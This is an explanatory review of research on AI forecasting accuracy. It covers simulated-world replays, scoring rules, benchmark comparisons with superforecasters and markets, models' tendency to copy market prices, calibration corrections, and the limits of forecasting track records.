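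On the mid-range Freeciv questions, the models' forecasts correlated only weakly with *q*, at 0.19 overall and at most 0.27 for any one model, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. The best model had an excess Brier score of 0.103, worse than the base rate (0.074) and a constant 50% forecast (0.075). The constant forecast had an advantage because the researchers had drawn equal numbers of questions from five bands of *q*. But the models also gave these events an average probability of 31%, when the true average was 50%. They did better on comparisons, such as whether one civilization would have more territory than another, where the correlation was 0.48.

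Lee and colleagues then revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked again. Where the fact changed the probability by more than five points, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction. But they misjudged the size of the change, and they didn't consistently overestimate or underestimate it across kinds of question. On average, their new forecasts were no closer to the new probability than their old ones.

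### Worse long-range forecasts from more capable models

In May, three of the same researchers had reported almost the opposite relationship with capability in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). They asked 28 models to forecast six Freeciv quantities, such as a civilization's treasury and its number of cities. Each model gave five percentiles for each quantity. The 90th percentile, for example, is the number that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below, according to the model. More capable models forecast better at the shortest range, 30 turns ahead (rank correlation +0.67), but worse at the longest, 210 turns ahead (−0.42, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.02).

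The researchers suspected that the cause was quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. To test this, they simulated epidemics in which cases rose exponentially until a public-health measure reduced transmission. The models saw 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers. A control used numbers that rose in a straight line and then dropped. The table gives the correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy for these tests and for real data. Where the study separated results by forecast range, the table gives the long-range result.

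| Data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Artificial straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1,339 seasons from 1928 to 1962 | −0.41 |
| Influenza, 50 regional seasons | +0.14 |

A drop alone therefore doesn't produce the reversal. The researchers did not test fast growth that continues without a break. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had broken there, so these results don't show how common the problem is. The measles data are a better guide because they include every usable season before the vaccine. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead. The long-range result is fragile, since removing the three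 Mistral models halved the correlation at 16 weeks from −0.40 to −0.20.

Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. Naming the country and starting date raised the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, naming the country made no difference, although four models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when the researchers asked them directly. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", but then followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

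Merrill and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and found that larger size and post-training each made the problem worse. They had each model continue the series of numbers instead of asking it for percentiles. Post-training made the long-range error at least ten times larger on 41% of the artificial epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but on none of the straight-line series used as a control.

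### Why yes-or-no questions hid the problem

The study scored percentile forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, such as more than 100 cases, more than 101, and so on. A yes-or-no question has only one threshold. If a model is 80% sure that there will be more than 500 cases, its Brier score on that question is the same whether its 90th percentile is 2,000 cases or two million. If the outbreak fades, CRPS is far worse for the forecast with the higher percentile.

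Merrill and colleagues showed the effect by scoring the same Freeciv forecasts with both the Brier score and CRPS. For the four quantities that often fall, they calculated the probability each model had given to an outcome above the median. Greater model capability correlated with better Brier scores (+0.50) but worse CRPS (−0.51). For measles 16 weeks ahead, the Brier correlation was positive at all nine thresholds tested, up to the 90th percentile of outcomes. The worse CRPS must therefore come from thresholds that few real outbreaks reach.

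### How the two results fit together

The November study also included forecasts of quantities in Freeciv, and more capable models did better on these at every range (a correlation of 0.59 overall). The most likely reason for the difference from May is the choice of questions. In May, the most negative long-range correlation was for treasuries (−0.46), which fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the worlds. For the three other quantities that often fall, the correlation was −0.26, which could be due to chance. For technologies and overall score, which are protected from long declines, the correlation was slightly positive. None of the November questions were about treasuries, and 240 of the 300 were about counts that can only rise, such as cities captured or technologies known.

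Reasoning settings may also have contributed. The Freeciv reversal in May was somewhat stronger (−0.56) among the 11 models that reasoned by default, and the November study kept reasoning low.

Epidemic forecasts also gave opposite results in May and November, probably because the models had different information. In May, they were given only numbers from the artificial epidemics. In November, the Starsim report gave the population, the infection rate and the number of people already infected. With a stated population of only 5,000, models had no reason to forecast a million cases, and more capable models forecast new infections better (0.75 without vaccination).

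Across the studies, the upper percentiles of forecasts are usually too low. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. In the November study, Freeciv outcomes exceeded it 55.8% of the time at 150 turns ahead, and measles cases exceeded it 82.3% of the time at 20 weeks. In the May study, more capable models gave higher 90th percentiles, which were closer to calibrated, but their scores were worse.

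This is possible because calibration measures only how often a percentile is too low, while the score also depends on how far off it is. For a 90th percentile, the loss is 0.1 times the error when the forecast is too high and 0.9 times the error when it is too low. Suppose seven outbreaks end with 100 cases and three with 1,000. One model puts its 90th percentile at 500 cases for all ten outbreaks, and another puts it at 20,000.

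| 90th percentile | Outcomes below it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70% | 163 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 1,963 |

The bold model's coverage is closer to 90%, but its loss is twelve times as large. Models can therefore set their upper percentiles too low in most cases, as the November study found, while the more capable ones incur large losses in the cases where they set them much too high. Merrill and colleagues call this failure overcommitment to growth, although the more capable models gave wider ranges. Those ranges stretched mainly upwards, so they allowed for even faster growth but not enough for a collapse.

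### What *q* measures

Each replay is deterministic once its seed is fixed, so a *q* of 0.3 is the probability given the complete saved state but not the seed. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric only if the seed is left out of the description.

Replays therefore don't remove the reference class problem. The researchers choose the reference class, and they could have chosen a different one. For Starsim, Lee and colleagues first pooled between 131 and 290 runs in which the number of infections by day 20 was within 15% of the number in the report. They later replaced these with 1,000 runs continued from the exact state on day 20. Both methods give correct frequencies, but for different classes of runs.

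The models see only the report, which omits much of the saved state. The Freeciv report, for instance, contains no map. Suppose a report fits two saved states equally well, and an event has a *q* of 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other. The best forecast from the report is 0.3. If a model says 0.4, its expected Brier score is

0.22 = 0.17 + 0.04 + 0.01

The 0.17 is due to chance and equals the average of q(1 − q) over the two states. The 0.04 is the variance of *q* between the states, an error that no reader of the report could avoid. The 0.01 is the model's mistake, the squared difference between 0.4 and 0.3. The last two add up to an excess score of 0.05, so in this example four fifths of the excess reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning.

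Replays alone can't separate those two parts, but a better forecast from the same report can show that a model reasoned poorly. In Starsim, the researchers put the report's numbers into the standard epidemic equations that the report names. Only seven of the 24 models beat this calculation, even though it gave a single number with no range. The other 17 had the information they needed for a better forecast. Misreading is unlikely to have caused the errors in Freeciv, because nine models that Lee and colleagues checked in June answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly.

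An independent Freeciv benchmark supports the view that much of the error is avoidable. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) scored eleven models on forecasts, on guesses about hidden features of the game and on the effects of interventions. The best model reached 29% of the estimated ceiling for a forecaster who knows the complete game state but not the future random numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51% from the same observations when it also had tools and a manual of game rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. The manual supplied knowledge as well as help with reasoning, so part of the gap comes from missing information about how the game works rather than about its current state.

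Neither version of ForecastBench-Sim includes a question about how much of a model's uncertainty is due to chance, but replays would make it possible to score the answers. Bengs and colleagues argued that a second-order distribution can't be scored properly against single outcomes, because nobody observes the probability itself. Replaying a world lets researchers measure that probability, *q*, to within sampling error. If a model answered "10% or 50%, equally likely", they could compare that answer with the measured *q*. A model given the game's rules but not the hidden state should produce a wide distribution, and one given the saved state should produce a narrow one around *q*.

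### From simulated worlds to the real one

Models rank in a fairly similar order when they forecast simulated and real events. Lee and colleagues compared the models' combined scores in the simulated worlds with three leaderboards for forecasts of real events and found rank correlations of 0.90 with FutureEval, 0.86 with Prophet Arena and 0.37 with ForecastBench. General capability could explain much of this agreement, because the correlations fell to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25 after the researchers adjusted for it, and none was clearly different from zero.

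A similar ranking doesn't guarantee similar errors. The best evidence that the same fault appears in both settings is that the upper percentiles were too low in both Freeciv and the measles records. The overestimation of rare events is harder to generalize because it halved when the researchers put more questions in each prompt. Correcting a model's forecasts of real disasters by the amount found in Micropolis might change them by far too much or too little.

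The simulated worlds are also simpler than the real one in ways that affect the probabilities of events. Programmers wrote the rules that decide when a tornado strikes, and the computer players in Freeciv follow fixed strategies, while people change theirs. The models' training data probably included text about these games. All the replays come from 27 worlds, and a thousand replays of one city don't show how well a model would forecast another. The researchers suggest training models on replayed worlds, where rewards could be based on measured probabilities instead of single outcomes, but they have not yet tested whether the forecasting skill would transfer to real events.

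## Forecasts of real events that happen once

Researchers test forecasts of real events by pooling hundreds of questions about different events and scoring each forecaster on the whole set. They compare AI systems with skilled human forecasters and with prices in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The best AI systems now do about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. It is less clear how much of that accuracy comes from the systems themselves, and how far it extends to other kinds of question.

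### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, releases 500 questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes two kinds. A program generates 250 "dataset questions" from public records. One example is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record in a month. The other 250 are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September 2025.

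Models come out at different times and answer different questions, so a model could get a better raw Brier score just by answering easier questions. The benchmark therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a market question, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price. If the price was 90% and the event didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.64 and an adjusted score of −0.17, which is better than the market's adjusted score of zero. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from the scores of all the forecasters.

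In October 2025, superforecasters led with a score of 0.081 (lower is better), ahead of GPT-4.5 with 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as Cassi's would arise by chance 41% of the time.

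Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several language models, and another model then weighs their reasoning. It was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about novel, one-off events. But it adds that the margins of error overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with a tie than with a win for AI.

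### The human baseline from 2024

Eight days later Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a rebuttal titled *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams and revise as news arrives, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. It also thinks that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

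The July result compares the superforecasters with systems that answered entirely different questions, so it depends on the difficulty adjustment. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis published that August, found one way the adjustment could be unfair. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so anyone with more of those questions has an advantage. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by less than 0.001. A larger weakness is that only 57 of their market questions have resolved.

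The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable as it ages, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Results from that round do not seem to have appeared by early December.

The forecasting site Metaculus has fresher human forecasts. In each season of its tournament, professional forecasters and AI systems, or bots, answer some of the same questions over the same period, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on other questions and combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median. It does the same for ten professionals. The teams' head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is

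100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of −20 means that if the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots gave it about 57%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
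| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last row comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table follows from that p-value. The result is compatible with a lead of up to about six points for either team. Six points is roughly the difference in score between forecasting 70% and 66% for an event that happens.

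Individual bots can trail professionals even when the two teams tie. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts helps the bots a lot, but only if the bots are good. The best bot in the spring scored −4.51 against the professionals on its own, while a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08.

These results answer much of the objection about the baseline. The professionals forecast in 2026, and Metaculus chose the questions, which included whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Some forecasters have changed their minds. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places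 in another Metaculus contest in August. (He works with a company that makes one of them.)

### Forecasts that copy the market

An AI system can get a good score on market questions by repeating the market price. ForecastBench's prompts for its main leaderboard include the price from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. The model submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point.

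Dominus calculated what copying is worth on the benchmark's published scale, the Brier Index:

100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50. On market questions, the benchmark's own models averaged 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. They would have done better by submitting the price unchanged, which would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

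Cassi's system and the superforecasters therefore both seem to have added information beyond the market price, though the evidence is thin. Of 527 sets of forecasts on the benchmark, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. But those people chose them for their high scores on mostly the same questions, so the argument is only partly convincing.

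The 442 failures are also less damning than they look. The adjusted scores compare forecasts with the market price on the day of the deadline, although Dominus describes the failures as forecasts worse than the price the forecasters were shown. The deadline price reflects ten more days of news and had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older price, so a system that copied the older price would count as worse than the market.

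Researchers can hide the market price from a system to find out whether it has information of its own. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIA Forecaster* with a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model search the news and forecast separately, and another model checks the points where they disagree. The table gives Brier scores on 76 market questions from ForecastBench.

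| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price, without search | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, without price | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

The system beat the market price without seeing it, so it can't have been copying the price unless news articles quoted the odds. Busier markets were harder to beat. On 322 questions about politics, economics and technology, each asked at five dates, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). Combining the two still did better than the price alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price lacked.

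All of these events had already happened when the researchers ran the tests, so a search could reveal the outcome. One search restricted to before 21 July 2024 returned a chess player's rating from that December. Alur and colleagues estimate that such leaks affected about 1.65% of search results. They also tested the system on markets that were still open. It scored 0.100 on the 64 that closed soon afterwards, compared with 0.111 for the market, but 64 questions are too few to show a real difference.

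### The 2026 World Cup

Sports results can't leak if the models forecast before the match. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four chatbots search the web about 24 hours before each of the tournament's 104 matches and give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. They also converted bookmakers' odds into probabilities by removing the bookmaker's margin. The Brier score here adds the squared errors for the three outcomes, so a forecaster who gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667.

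| Forecaster | Most likely outcome correct | Brier score | ECE of top pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.471 | 0.116 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 0.473 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.483 | 0.068 |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.471 | 0.097 |
| Bookmakers' odds | 68.3% | 0.469 | not given |

None of the models were more accurate than the betting odds, although the differences are tiny for a sample of 104 matches. For the knockout rounds the researchers used opening odds, which may have been older than the news the models found. The models' probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the odds at 0.97 to 0.99, and all four models picked the same outcome in 92% of matches.

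Such a high correlation could arise without copying, because forecasters who know the same facts about two football teams should reach similar numbers. Every Claude forecast mentioned the odds. Only 12% of Gemini's did, and its reasoning was mostly about attack, defence and recent form, yet its probabilities still tracked the odds closely. GPT-4.5's 26 exact matches on ForecastBench are much harder to explain by shared knowledge.

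Good Judgment's strongest example of human forecasters' independence from the market concerns US interest rates. It describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market's accuracy and explained that it had relied heavily on market data. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters kept their forecast at 100% while the market's stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but one success is weak evidence. If the market's forecast was 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064 and theirs was zero. At those probabilities, one wrong forecast would erase the advantage over the market that they gained from 24 right ones, which is three years of the Federal Reserve's regular meetings.

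### Which way the forecasts err

The best-calibrated forecaster is not always the most accurate. In the World Cup study, Gemini had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score.

A calibration curve shows whether forecasts are too high or too low. Researchers group forecasts by probability and plot the share of events that happened in each group against the forecast probability. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated. For all four World Cup models, the curve for the top pick lay above the diagonal. Their favourites won more often than forecast, so the models were underconfident.

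This may reflect the tournament more than the models. Teams that the bookmakers gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time, so the odds were underconfident too. The sample is also small. If 104 matches fall evenly into five groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance.

Alur and colleagues found that models also "hedge too much and are too cautious" on a much wider range of questions. When forecasting whether a swimmer would keep a world record for another month, OpenAI's o3 estimated the chance of losing the record at about 0.13% per week, but then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.

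Their remedy is Platt scaling, which passes every forecast through the same curve. The simplest version replaces a forecast *p* with

pᵃ ÷ [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

This raises the odds to the power *a*. A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. With *a* = √3 (about 1.73), the odds become 4.34, a probability of 81%. A value of *a* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a value below 1 moves them towards it. A fuller version also has a term that shifts all the forecasts up or down.

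| Original forecast | 1% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Platt scaling with *a* = √3 | 0.035% | 19% | 50% | 81% | 99.8% |

Suppose a model gives 70% to 100 events and 81 of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.166, and changing the forecasts to 81% improves it to 0.154. If only 70 had happened, the original forecasts would have been calibrated, and the same change would have worsened the score from 0.210 to 0.222. This correction, called Platt scaling, also makes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse. If a model gives 45% to an event that happens, the correction lowers the forecast to 41%.

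On ForecastBench questions, Platt scaling with a coefficient of √3 improved the Bridgewater system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The researchers took √3 from earlier theoretical work rather than choosing it to suit these questions. When they instead fitted the scaling to a different set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104.

Alur and colleagues suspect that RLHF makes models hedge, but they didn't test this. Their results suggest that RLHF isn't the whole explanation, because the superforecasters' median was also too cautious, with a best *a* of 1.72. Combining forecasts can cause this caution, whether the forecasts come from people or models. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. If the two pieces are independent, together they justify odds of 2.33 × 2.33 to 1, or a probability of 84%, but the average of the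 two forecasts is 70%.

Other evidence is mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses up to May, reports that Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But bots that did well also tended to cap their forecasts, for instance by never going above 97%. Bots sometimes give a near-certain answer because they treat an open question as already settled, and Platt scaling increases the penalty for this mistake. *Can AI outpredict humans?* reports that the bots' five worst results against the professionals in the third quarter of 2024 came from more moderate forecasts, of between 70% and 75%, for events that didn't happen. The professionals had given those events much lower probabilities.

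Stronger systems may need less correction. The system in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) keeps a running summary of the evidence and revises its probability after each search. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, Platt scaling had almost no effect on its score. Murphy warns that using one correction curve for all questions can worsen good extreme forecasts, such as a 99% chance that a record will stand, and therefore fits a separate shift for each source of questions.

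This caution is surprising because models are overconfident in quizzes. One possible reason is that in a quiz the model rates an answer it has just chosen, while in a forecast it rates a claim that somebody else wrote. All of these forecasting studies use stated probabilities and none compares them with token probabilities, so the evidence on which is better still comes from questions with known answers.

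### Where a good record stops helping

If a system has been accurate and calibrated on several hundred questions about political and economic events up to three months ahead, it is reasonable to trust its next forecast of that kind. The record is weaker evidence for questions that differ from those in it. Even ForecastBench's market questions are less varied than they seem. According to Dominus, half of them had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so market participants considered them nearly settled.

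The models' record may also depend on seeing a market price. Most of the benchmark's models lost nearly all their skill on market questions when the price was hidden. Someone who asks about a private lawsuit or a small company's survival has no market price to supply, so the tests that hid the price are a better guide for such questions.

**Long horizons.** Some dataset questions on ForecastBench have deadlines ten years away. By then, the developer will have replaced the model several times. Scoring only the questions that have resolved early can also mislead. Suppose 100 events each have a 10% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over the period. After one year, about one has happened and the other 99 questions are still open. The resolved questions would then show a forecast of 10% for events that happened in 100% of cases. Skill at short-term forecasting may not extend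 to longer horizons either, since more capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead.

**Rare catastrophes.** If a forecaster gives low probabilities to 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, their true average probability could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 events. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions are far too few to test such low forecasts.

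Corrections fitted to ordinary questions can also improve a system's overall score while making its warnings of disaster much worse. For example, Platt scaling with *a* = √3 lowers a 1% forecast of disaster to 0.035%, or about 1 in 2,900. That change would matter a great deal to an insurer, but it improves the Brier score by only 0.0001 if the disaster doesn't happen.

**Conditional questions.** Governments often want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. A forecast of the crime rate if a city cuts its police budget can be scored only if the city makes the cut. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

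Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the question a government cares about. Suppose a weak economy makes voters turn to the opposition. The probability of a recession is then higher if the opposition wins, although its victory doesn't cause the recession. To estimate the effect of the victory, a forecaster has to compare cases in which the economy and all other relevant factors are the same. Alexander points out that this is more practical for AI than for people, since ten yes-or-no factors already produce 1,024 combinations. But nobody will observe what would have happened if the other side had won, so real outcomes can't directly confirm the estimate. Researchers can check such estimates in simulated worlds, where they can reload the game and change one thing.

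**AI progress.** Forecasts in this field do get checked against outcomes, and they have done badly. Alexander writes that leading forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of progress every year, most recently with their 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem, though some experts he consulted don't think the field is a special case. A forecaster could raise all such probabilities to match past results, but those misses largely share one cause, so they are a weak guide to how big the increase should be. The increase would improve the forecasts if progress keeps exceeding expectations by a similar amount, but make them worse if progress slows or forecasters have already adjusted.
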